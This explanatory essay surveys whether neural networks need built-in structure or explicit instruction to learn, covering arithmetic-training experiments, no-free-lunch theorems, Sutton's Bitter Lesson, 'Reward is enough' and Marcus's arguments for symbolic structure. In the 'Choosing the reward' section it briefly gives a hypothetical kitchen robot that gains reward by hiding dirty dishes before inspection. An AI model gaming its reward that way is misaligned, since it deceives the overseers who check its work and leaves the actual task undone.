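# Do neural networks need built-in knowledge or explicit instruction to learn tasks?

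## What it means to give a neural network knowledge

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers from data, so programmers do not write out the steps of the task as they would in ordinary software. Since the 1980s researchers have disagreed about how much people must give a network before it can learn a task reliably. Some hold that a general-purpose network with a clear goal and enough computation will learn the rest. Others hold that people must also supply structure, well-chosen examples, intermediate steps or written instructions. The answer affects where people who build these systems should put their effort, and whether users can rely on abilities that nobody specified.

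### How a network learns

The program consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights are the adjustable part. A small research model has about ten million of them, and a large language model has many billions.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right one. For a network that predicts the next character, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct character. The loss is about 1.6 if that probability is 20% and about 0.1 if it is 90%. Gradient descent works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes all these directions at once, working back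 from the output layer. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes backpropagation as "a series of small adjustments". Training repeats the step thousands or millions of times, and nothing in the procedure refers to a particular task such as addition, grammar or chess.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) in mostly human-written text. Nobody has to label the text, since it already shows which token came next. But it contains a lot of human knowledge, including many worked arithmetic problems.

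Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The mathematics can stay the same, but somebody picked or wrote these examples for a purpose.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. People can train the model this way without showing it a correct solution, as long as they have a way to recognise one. A reward that depends only on whether the final result is right is called an outcome reward.

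### Stating the goal and stating the method

Goal-only training grades the network on the final answer or outcome and never on the steps. Explicit specification means stating how to do the task, in steps, rules or procedures. In a programming exercise from the University of Illinois, students train a tiny language model to compute 82+78 both ways. In one version, the training text goes straight from the question to 160. In the other, the text first shows the work for each column (2+8=10, carry 1; 8+7+1=16, carry 1) and then gives 160. The second version uses intermediate supervision, which means giving the network training targets for the steps as well as the answer. Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought when a model writes it before its answer.

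Both versions use gradient descent on training text whose contents a person has chosen. Any deliberate transfer of human knowledge into a learning system counts as knowledge injection, though people who work on language models often use the term more narrowly, to mean adding new facts to a trained model.

### Five places where knowledge can enter

People can put knowledge into a network through its architecture, the choice of training examples, targets for intermediate steps, the reward or curriculum, and text they give the trained model. The sum 128+367=495 is simple enough to illustrate all five.

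A network's architecture determines which units connect to which and which weights must stay equal. Someone who knows how addition works can wire a network to line up tens with tens and pass a carry to the left. At the extreme, the designer sets every weight by hand and the network has nothing left to learn. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist, runs a public contest for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. By April 2026, the leading entry with hand-set weights had 10 weights, and the leading entry that learned its weights from data had 62. The learned entry also depends a good deal on its design, since its maker fixed in advance that the digits lie along an arc of a circle and that several blocks of weights are copies of one another.

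Training examples convey knowledge through both their content and their format. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a small network from random weights to add numbers of up to three digits. When the numbers are drawn at random, only about one sum in 10,000 adds two one-digit numbers, and most sums involve one or two carries. The team therefore built a set of 10,000 examples that included all 100 one-digit sums and roughly 2,500 sums for each possible number of carries, and accuracy rose.

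They also tried writing the answer backwards, as 594. A language model writes from left to right, so in the ordinary format it has to start with the 4 of 495, which depends on all the columns to its right. Changing 367 to 377, for example, turns the 4 into a 5. When the answer is written backwards, the model can work out each digit from just two digits and a carry. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests another problem with the ordinary format. During training, the network gets the correct earlier digits as input, and it can use them as clues to the later ones without learning to add. For instance, when two one-digit numbers add up to ten or more, the last digit of the sum is more likely to be small.

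With targets for intermediate steps, a person writes out the working. For 128+367 a short version records a digit and a carry for each column: 5 carry 1, 9 carry 0, 4 carry 0. A long version also shows which digits go into each step and how they add up. The four formats gave very different results:

| Training text for 128+367 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The answer, 495 | Accuracy levels off slightly above 85%, even with 10,000 examples |
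| The answer reversed, 594 | Accuracy jumps at around 2,500 examples |
| Digit and carry for each column, then 495 | Perfect with 2,000 examples |
| Every step in detail, then 495 | Perfect with 1,000 examples |

The longer texts take more computation per example, so the last row does not necessarily require the least computation overall. The steps also have to suit the network. For subtraction, Lee and colleagues compared two written procedures. One subtracts column by column and handles a negative result at the end. The other, which most people would use, first checks which number is larger and swaps them if necessary. The familiar method did considerably worse, mostly because the network got the comparison wrong.

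A more recent experiment counts against teaching networks the way schools teach children. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same size on a million sums of four numbers. The networks learned the highest digit first and then worked down, even when the answers were written backwards, and they learned faster with the ordinary format. The researchers propose that gradient descent picks up correlations between individual digits and the total. The leading digit of one number gives some information about the leading digit of the total, but the units digit of one number, taken alone, gives none about the total's units digit. When they replaced the leading digit of the answers with a random one, the networks failed to learn the lower digits at all. The experiment used four numbers per sum and a hundred times as many examples as the earlier one,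 so it does not overturn that result, but it does mean that the advice to write answers backwards applies to a particular setting.

Whoever designs the reward decides what earns credit. A pure outcome reward gives one point for 495 and nothing for 494. A more generous reward could give a third of a point per correct digit, which builds in the knowledge that the digits are separate parts of the problem. A curriculum is a choice of the order or mix of easy and hard examples. It might begin with sums that need no carrying. Several of the contest entries that learned from data used a curriculum.

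Finally, a person can give text to a model whose weights no longer change, which might be an instruction ("start from the right and write down each carry") or a solved example. Lee and colleagues found that one example sum in the prompt greatly improved accuracy and that further examples added little. For an AI agent, the text may be a skill file, which is a written procedure, sometimes with scripts, that the agent can read while it works. A skill file for addition could contain a short program that adds the numbers, so the network would not have to.

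### Why no learner starts from nothing

Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 1980 in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that a learner given nothing but data could never generalize beyond its examples.

Suppose a learner must predict whether adding two binary digits produces a carry. There are four possible inputs, and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible yes-or-no rules. If the training examples are 0+0, 0+1 and 1+0, all with the answer "no", two rules fit: "never carry" and "carry only for 1+1". Nothing in the examples favors either one. With only two training examples, four rules would fit, and they would split two against two on each unseen input. The same even split occurs in larger problems if every rule is a candidate, so Mitchell's unbiased learner can only repeat its examples.

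It lacks an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a preference for the simplest hypothesis as the most common inductive bias. In the tiny adder, that preference would probably select the wrong rule, "never carry", whereas someone who already knows arithmetic would choose correctly.

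David Wolpert turned the point into what people now call the no-free-lunch theorems. His 1996 paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, shows that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, "as many" problems on which the first does better on unseen cases as problems on which the second does. For yes-or-no questions, every algorithm averages 50% on unseen cases across all possible problems. Cross-validation, for example, tries several methods on held-out data and keeps the best, but a perverse procedure that keeps the worst does equally well on average across all possible problems.

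In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that the theorem does not support building special knowledge into each system, though researchers often cite it for this purpose. Nearly all possible problems are noise, which does not compress. A random string of bits has less than one chance in 500,000 of having a description 20 bits shorter than itself. Real datasets, however, compress well. Neural networks also tend to produce simple outputs, even with random weights, and networks designed for images generalised on tabular data about airline delays and advertising clicks. One broad preference for simplicity might therefore work for a very wide range of tasks.

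Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, takes a stricter view. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to, and knowing that real problems are not uniformly random does not establish which algorithm to use. He is right that arguments from simplicity rely on an assumption about the world, though Goldblum and his co-authors have evidence for their assumption. The theorem leaves open whether the necessary bias must be specific to the task, and whether a person has to supply it.

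A bias can also be hard or soft. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, as the classic hard case. They apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, and so exclude most solutions in which position changes what the filter detects. A soft bias favours such solutions and leaves the others possible. Wilson prefers soft biases, since data may fit an assumption only roughly, and gives a formula that in effect puts a price on a bias. For error rates, with probability at least 1 − δ,

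$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here R(h) is the error rate of a rule h on new cases, R̂(h) is its error rate on n training examples, and P(h) is the weight assigned to the rule before anyone saw the data. To keep the two error rates within ten percentage points of each other with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 35,000 examples for a rule with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and about 3,600 for one with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, and actual learning may need far fewer examples. But the formula shows how knowledge and data can substitute for each other, and why knowledge should matter less as data accumulate. The dispute is therefore over which knowledge a network needs, how much of it, and who supplies it.

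### From expert systems to hints

Early AI systems got most of their knowledge directly from people. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, used if-then rules that programmers drew from specialists. Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984, tried to do the same for common sense, and its staff entered facts and rules by hand for decades. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, called this approach "learning by being told" and listed its problems. Rule sets were rarely complete or correct, large ones could be intolerably slow, and the full effects of changing one rule were hard to predict.

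Yaser Abu-Mostafa proposed in 1990 that people could give a network part of what they know, in the form of "hints", and let it learn the rest. In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) defines a hint as any known property of the function to be learned, and turns it into training examples. For instance, addition gives the same result in either order, so a trainer can feed in 128+367 and 367+128 and penalise the squared difference between the two outputs. The network then learns this property without being given the answer to either sum. *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* describes a variant, the "catalytic" hint, in which the network also has to learn a feature that is useful for the main task. For addition, the carry would be such a feature, which makes catalytic hints an early form of intermediate supervision.

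Towell and Shavlik built a whole rule set into a network. Each intermediate conclusion became a unit and each dependency a weighted connection, so that before training the network classified examples as the rules did. They then corrected it with backpropagation. They tested the method on finding two kinds of site in DNA, promoters (short sequences that precede genes) and splice junctions. Their promoter rules failed to recognise any of the 53 promoters in the data. Even so, with few training examples, the network that began from those rules had an error rate about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and on the largest training set for splice junctions the ordinary network was ahead by two points. They thought this might be because the rules kept the network from reaching a very different solution.

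Lappin's later review, *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025), also finds that inserting grammatical structure into language models yields gains of mostly 1 to 2%. Lappin adds that gains from inserted rules and symbols tend to diminish as the plain networks get more data.

### Abilities that nobody wrote in

People who would rather leave knowledge out often point to emergent abilities, but "emergent" has two meanings. In the sense that Jason Wei and colleagues popularised in 2022, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, a pattern that depends partly on how researchers measure the ability. In the other sense, an ability is emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Lee and colleagues use the second sense when they remark that large language models can do basic arithmetic although their training objective is only to predict the next token.

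An ability can be emergent in one sense but not the other. For example, an ability that nobody trained for could improve smoothly with size rather than appear suddenly. A sudden improvement can also be emergent in neither sense. The small networks in the addition experiment went from failure to near-perfect accuracy within a few thousand examples, but their size never changed and the team was training them to add.

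There are three competing positions on how to give a neural network knowledge, or whether to do so at all. The first, which Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" made famous, is that general methods with a goal and ever more computation will outperform whatever people build in. The second, which Lake and colleagues argue for, is that a machine needs structure such as intuitive physics and causal models before it can learn as quickly and flexibly as people do. The third is that the network itself can stay general if people supply what they know as training data, including demonstrations and worked steps.

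## The case for a general learner with only a goal

The best-known argument for building in as little as possible is a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award for it, looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same sequence of events in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the problem, made progress for a while, and then lost to a more general method that used far more computation. The argument has four premises:

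1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper.
2. Building in human knowledge improves a system in the short term.
3. In the long run those improvements level off, and the built-in knowledge can hold back further progress.
4. Search (trying many possible moves or solutions and comparing them) and learning keep improving as computation grows.

Sutton concludes that people should build in only the methods of discovery and leave the discoveries to the machine.

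The falling cost of computation matters because research takes years. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it grows fourfold over a three-year project and about a hundredfold over ten years. If computing power stayed constant, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system, and Sutton thinks most researchers have worked as though it were constant.

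A team could in principle build in knowledge and scale up as well, so the levelling-off needs its own explanation. Sutton's reasons are mostly practical. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other, they become attached to their own ideas, and knowledge-heavy systems get complicated in ways that make them harder to scale. He also thinks the world is endlessly complex, so any simple account of space, objects or symmetry will leave most of it out.

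The vision example is less clear-cut than the others, because the deep networks that beat earlier programs still had some human knowledge built in. They had less than the early programs, which looked for edges or simple solid shapes. But Sutton notes that they still use convolution and certain invariances, and convolution is the hard bias that Wilson describes, a human assumption about how images work.

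### How much the lesson claims

People use the phrase "bitter lesson" for a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that methods that relied heavily on human knowledge have lost in the past. The strong claim is that a large network with a goal and enough computation needs nothing more from its designers.

The history does not establish the strong claim that a general learner needs only a goal and more computation. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as largely a scaled-up version of a 1990s backgammon program. But he added that its makers had also found a new way to search. More computation would not have supplied that idea.

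Sutton himself holds a weaker view. He told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation, and he said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He agreed with Patel's summary of the lesson, which was that researchers' hand-tuning works but scales much worse than computation. On that reading, the essay is mainly advice about where researchers should spend their time.

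### One reward, many abilities

*The Bitter Lesson* leaves open what goal the learner should have. Two years later, in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind proposed that a very simple goal might be sufficient if the environment is rich enough. They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward.

They use the standard formal setting of reinforcement learning. At each time step t, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action on the basis of everything it has observed and done so far. It also receives a single number, the reward R_t, and its objective is to maximise some total of these numbers, such as the discounted sum

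$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger low, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places later and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, planning, memory and a kind of social intelligence all increase the same reward, so nobody needs to define a separate training target for each. Silver and colleagues also think the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might eventually have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation.

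The hypothesis is hard to test as an interpretation of animals, because almost any useful ability could have served some reward. A review in TechTalks, *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it was repeatedly asserted without specific evidence. Course slides from McGill University present the paper more kindly, as a thought experiment. But Silver and colleagues also predict that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will in practice become generally intelligent. That prediction could turn out to be false, although they set no date for it and don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need.

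In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues also concede that an agent needs innate knowledge in some environments. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Animals get innate knowledge from evolution, and machines get it from their designers. But Silver and colleagues expect learned knowledge to matter more as environments become richer and lives longer, because no designer could anticipate everything.

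Other critics, including Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, dispute that a single number can suffice as a reward. A similarly titled journal reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, discusses vector rewards, which keep a separate score for each objective. Suppose a kitchen robot earns one point for each clean plate and loses five for each broken one. Twelve clean plates and one broken plate give a total of 7, and so do seven clean plates and no breakages, so the robot has no reason to prefer the outcome without breakages. Silver and colleagues had already noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but somebody has to choose the weights and may not choose them carefully.

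### From human data to experience

By 2025 the most general AI systems were language models. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that training on human text made AI far more versatile than earlier game-playing programs. But they doubt that imitation alone can take a system beyond human ability in important fields, because good human data are running out and no existing text contains discoveries that nobody has made. They want agents to produce their own data by acting and observing what happens, over months or years instead of within one conversation.

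One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program. It had human help at the start, in the form of about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, but it then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

Much of Silver and Sutton's case concerns where rewards should come from. At present, an expert often rates a model's answer before anyone has tried it. They call this prejudgement and think it limits the model to ideas the expert can appreciate. A grounded reward instead measures a consequence of the answer. For a cake recipe, it might be whether the person who ate the cake liked it.

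An agent that pursued one such signal might not do what its user wanted, so they propose a second network that turns the user's request into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then change the combination if the user is dissatisfied. The agent would do most of its learning independently, guided by a small amount of human feedback.

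Silver and Sutton also want agents to be free to reason in ways that don't resemble human thought. A system trained to copy human reasoning a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and it would have needed to interact with the world to learn that those explanations were wrong. They admit that such agents may be harder to interpret and will give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

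Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A system that starts from human text can therefore contribute to discoveries that go beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton's doubts were about imitation "in isolation", and a computer can check a proof, so the result fits their view that a learner needs a real test of success. It fits less well with their suggestion that the human-centred approach to reinforcement learning limits what agents can discover.

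### Why Sutton doubts language models

Sutton is much less sure that language models fit *The Bitter Lesson* than the many people who cite it as a reason to build ever larger ones. He told Patel that they are clearly a way to use massive computation, but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". More human text makes them better, just as more human knowledge made early game programs better, and the internet is finite. If systems that learn from experience overtake language models, that will be another case of a general method beating one that relies on human knowledge. By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

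Sutton also objects that language models lack a goal. He does not count predicting the next token as one, because it does not change anything in the world. When people use the model, nothing in the setup determines whether it said the right thing, and its weights stay fixed.

Patel replied that pretraining gives a model a reasonable starting point because it lets the model get some answers right, which reinforcement learning can then build on. He mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a model looking for a proof has a goal, but thought mathematics was closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the physical world behaves.

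Their main disagreement was over whether to start with human knowledge and add experience later. Sutton said this was always possible and didn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always had been. He speculated that this was because researchers became too committed to the human knowledge. This part of the case therefore depends on researchers' habits, not on any known limit of the networks. It also looks weaker now that companies such as DeepSeek have used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning.

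Sutton told Patel that gradient descent will not make a network generalise well, and that when networks do generalise well, it is because researchers kept trying things until they found a version that did. If he is right, scale may not be enough, and today's networks contain a good deal of human judgement that nobody wrote down as a rule. He probably overstates the point, since Goldblum and colleagues found a bias towards simplicity even in untrained networks.

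### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. They think agents need this because the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. They call this the big world hypothesis. An agent can have only rough approximations of the world, and it has to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

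For the same reason, they think it is a mistake to rely on training data generated by a program (synthetic data). Javed gives the example of a drone meant to navigate by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would first have to work out what the right data look like, so progress would depend on the supply of experts. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers from Sequoia Capital, objected that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and fix them when they failed to match reality. This is a good argument that synthetic data is expensive, but it also implies that synthetic data can work when a task is valuable enough to pay for the engineers.

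The main technical obstacle for Oak Lab is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses what it learned before. Sutton wants each weight to have its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. He would combine this with continual backprop, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Unlike ordinary backpropagation, it keeps adding units with new random weights during training. Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

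David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners" with reinforcement learning. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. It has since arranged to get Nvidia chips through Google and hired six senior people, four of them from DeepMind. As of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published any research results. Investors' confidence in Silver is not evidence that the method works.

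### Choosing the reward

A learner with only a goal still needs someone to state the goal. Silver and colleagues suggest in a footnote that their kitchen robot's reward for cleanliness could come from occasional human inspection. The robot might earn as much reward by hiding the dirty dishes before an inspection as by washing them. The pebble argument does not address this problem, because it concerns whether an agent becomes intelligent, while a user usually wants a particular job done.

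Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward is a better answer. People change the targets they set one another when they notice someone gaming them, and a reward network could change in the same way before much harm was done. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. An adjustable reward also reintroduces human knowledge. For an agent that helps someone learn Spanish, they suggest exam results as the reward, and whoever wrote the exam had to decide what counts as knowing Spanish.

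### Finding the reward

An agent may also never receive a reward. Suppose a network that knows no arithmetic is rewarded only for correctly adding two ten-digit numbers. The answer can have eleven digits, so a random guess is right about once in 100 billion attempts, and every wrong guess earns the same reward of zero.

Sutton's answer to rare rewards is temporal-difference learning, a method he developed in the 1980s. The agent learns a value function V, which estimates the future reward from any situation s. After each step it calculates

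$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where R is the reward for that step and s′ is the new situation. If a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, captures a piece and then puts it at 70%, δ is 0.2 (taking γ as 1 and R as 0). The increase reinforces the capture long before the game ends. Sutton told Patel that the same process could reward the steps towards a goal ten years away, such as building a successful startup.

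But if the value function V starts at zero everywhere and no attempt has earned a reward, δ is zero at every step and the agent learns nothing from it. A chess program that plays against itself avoids this problem because one side often wins, however badly both play, but the adding network has no opponent.

Sutton points out that agents can learn from everything they observe, not just from reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn to predict its observations or watch other agents. These methods may well help, but they aren't guaranteed to. AlphaProof's human proofs and the pretraining that Patel defends both make early successes more likely.

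### Extending the trend

Sutton agrees that the bitter lesson is not a law. He called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and told Patel that it doesn't have to hold for the next 70 years. The lesson is also hard to refute because "the long run" has no end date, so a system with built-in knowledge could lead for ten years and still lose later.

Towell and Shavlik's experiments on DNA give the lesson some independent support, since their built-in rules helped most when examples were few. But Sutton's argument is about the amount of computation, not the number of examples. In Go, more computation produces more examples, because a computer that is twice as fast can play about twice as many games against itself. An agent that gives health advice, however, cannot collect a month of someone's sleep data in less than a month, no matter how fast its computer is. Silver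 and Sutton acknowledge this limit and suggest that it may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

Their solution is a world model, in which the agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions so that it can test them without waiting for real results. DeepMind's MuZero did this for board games and Atari games, but Javed thinks nobody has yet done it with abstractions the agent discovers for itself. Until somebody does, the argument for a general learner is strongest where a computer can generate experience quickly and score it exactly, as in games and formal proofs, and much weaker where each trial takes weeks or can hurt someone.

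## The case for building structure into the system

Where mistakes can do serious harm, it may be better to start with some knowledge than to learn everything by trial and error. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on the side of a cliff. Marcus is a leading advocate of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His main argument is that ordinary networks miss some generalisations however long they train, so designers have to build in the machinery for making them.

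### Copying a binary number

Marcus's standard demonstration dates from 1998 and reappears in his *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). A multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, has to copy binary numbers. It trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, and then has to copy odd numbers, which end in 1.

| Input | Typical person | Typical network |
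|---|---|---|
| 1100 (even) | 1100 | 1100 |
| 0011 (odd) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 (odd) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (odd) | 1111 | 1110 |

The failure follows from how gradient descent works. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, repeated the experiment with five-digit numbers and an even simpler network, which computes each output digit as a weighted sum of the input digits:

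$$\hat{y}_j=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_{ji}\,x_i$$

To copy the last digit, the weight w₅₅ from the last input to the last output has to become 1. But gradient descent changes each weight by an amount proportional to

$$(\hat{y}_j-x_j)\,x_i$$

and the last input, x₅, is 0 in every training example. The product is therefore always 0, and w₅₅ keeps whatever value it started with. The network's squared error was below 0.00001 on even numbers and 0.99 on odd ones. Marcus found that adding hidden layers, or more units to each layer, does not help.

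As with the carry in the tiny adder, two rules fit the training data equally well: copy every digit, or copy the first four and write 0. People choose the first rule because they treat every position alike. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) raises a fair objection to comparing people with networks here. Copying is obvious to a person who sees the input and output written in the same form, but a network has separate input and output units, with nothing to indicate that the fifth input corresponds to the fifth output.

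The same problem arises with letters. Suppose someone learns that AA, GG and LL are good words and that AG and GL are bad ones, and then has to judge YY and YZ. Most people immediately say that YY is good. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that a broad class of learners, including deep feedforward networks trained with backpropagation, cannot generalise in this way if each letter has its own input unit. The units for Y and Z stay off throughout training, so the network learns nothing that distinguishes them. If each letter is instead represented as a pattern across several shared units, the network can generalise to some extent.

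### Operations over variables

Marcus's remedy comes from ordinary programming. A variable such as x is a placeholder, an instance is a particular value such as 3, and a binding temporarily links the two. An operation, such as adding 2, applies to the variable whatever its value. A programmer who writes y = x + 2 can trust the result for x = 1,000,003 without having tried that number. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) explains that the operation must be defined uniformly for every possible value of x, not just for a stored sample.

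A network that has only been fitted to examples offers no such guarantee. Marcus mentions a system that could correctly add as many as six 1s but failed with seven or more. He compares it to a loop in a computer program that works only for counts below seven.

Marcus thinks common sense needs the same generality. People know that if they break a bottle of liquid, some of it will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size and even if the drink is new to them. When he gave OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 the start of a sentence about breaking a glass bottle of water, it generated a continuation in which the water "will probably roll".

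Marcus concludes that reliable AI needs both symbol manipulation and deep learning, since operations over variables don't by themselves explain how to learn anything. He also wants large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, a capacity for reasoning, and internal models that keep track of what is where. He doesn't think *The Bitter Lesson* counts against this, because Sutton's examples come from closed-ended tasks such as Go and speech recognition. Working out how to fix the air filter on Apollo 13, by contrast, was a one-off problem that nobody could have practised millions of times.

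### Other ways to solve the copying task

Mitchell and colleagues found four ways to make a network copy odd numbers, none of which adds a symbol-manipulating module. In one, they swapped the codes, so the network received the digit 1 as 0 and the digit 0 as 1. The last input was then always on during training, so its weight could change. They call this a "cheap hack" because it would fail if more than one digit stayed fixed.

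Convolution was a better solution. It uses the same weights at every position, so whatever the network learns about copying the first four digits also applies to the fifth. The network copied odd numbers almost perfectly, and the same weights would work for numbers of any length. It succeeded because its designers assumed, as a person would, that every position works the same way. The copying task is therefore strong evidence that a network needs a suitable bias, but weaker evidence that the bias must consist of symbols and rules.

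In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus claims that networks are good at interpolating between known examples and poor at extrapolating beyond them. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, replied that no method extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes old and new cases similar. Mitchell and colleagues offer Edmond Halley's work as a counterexample. In 1705, he used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet with a 75-year orbit, twice as long as any orbit Newton knew. Dietterich could respond that Newton's law is such a representation.

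*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes a middle position. Natural data such as photographs make up a small, structured part of all possible inputs. A network that has learned this structure can handle many inputs outside the range of its examples, but is probably still weak on inputs that don't share the structure. This narrower version of Marcus's claim is more plausible, but the weakness matters less often as training data become more varied.

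### Choosing what to build in

Marcus argues that even AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, relied on built-in structure, though its makers described it as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Its programmers gave it the rules, the layout of the board, convolutional layers and a method of searching through possible moves. They also wrote code to exploit the reflections and rotations of a Go board, then removed it when they adapted the system to chess, where those symmetries don't hold.

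Marcus admits that this shows only that the program had built-in structure, not how much structure other tasks need. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, he proposed ten candidates for innate structure, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun said that none of them had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun himself had concluded in his 1989 work on convolution that networks generalise better as people build in more knowledge.

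François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a shorter list. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he takes four kinds of "core knowledge" from developmental psychology:

- objects, which hold together, persist and affect one another only by contact
- agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently
- small numbers, and how to add, subtract and compare them
- basic geometry, such as distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another

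Chollet thinks people can't be born with much more specifically human knowledge than this, because evolution passes on information slowly and only about things that stay the same for a very long time.

Chollet's main concern is how to measure intelligence. Developers can make a system skilled at any known task by giving it enough task-specific knowledge or training data, so a fair test has to state what it assumes the test-taker already knows. But he also argues that general AI systems should have the four priors hard-coded. This does not follow from the argument about testing, because a test can assume that a system knows what an object is whether a programmer or a training set supplied that knowledge. Hard-coded priors can still be useful. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network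 that used them to solve 13% of a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's test.

### Start-up software

Lake and colleagues also begin with abilities that appear early in childhood, which they call "start-up software". It consists of intuitive physics, such as the knowledge that objects are solid and continue to exist, and intuitive psychology, the knowledge that other people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can infer that the character on the screen is looking for rewards and avoiding harm, and then work out which objects are good and which are bad.

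Lake and colleagues contrast recognising patterns with building models. Pattern recognition means learning which features go with a certain label or reward. A learner that builds a causal model can also explain an event, imagine how it could have gone differently and plan what to do. They think people can build such models from very few examples because people can make new ideas out of familiar parts, which is called compositionality, and can use what they learned from earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

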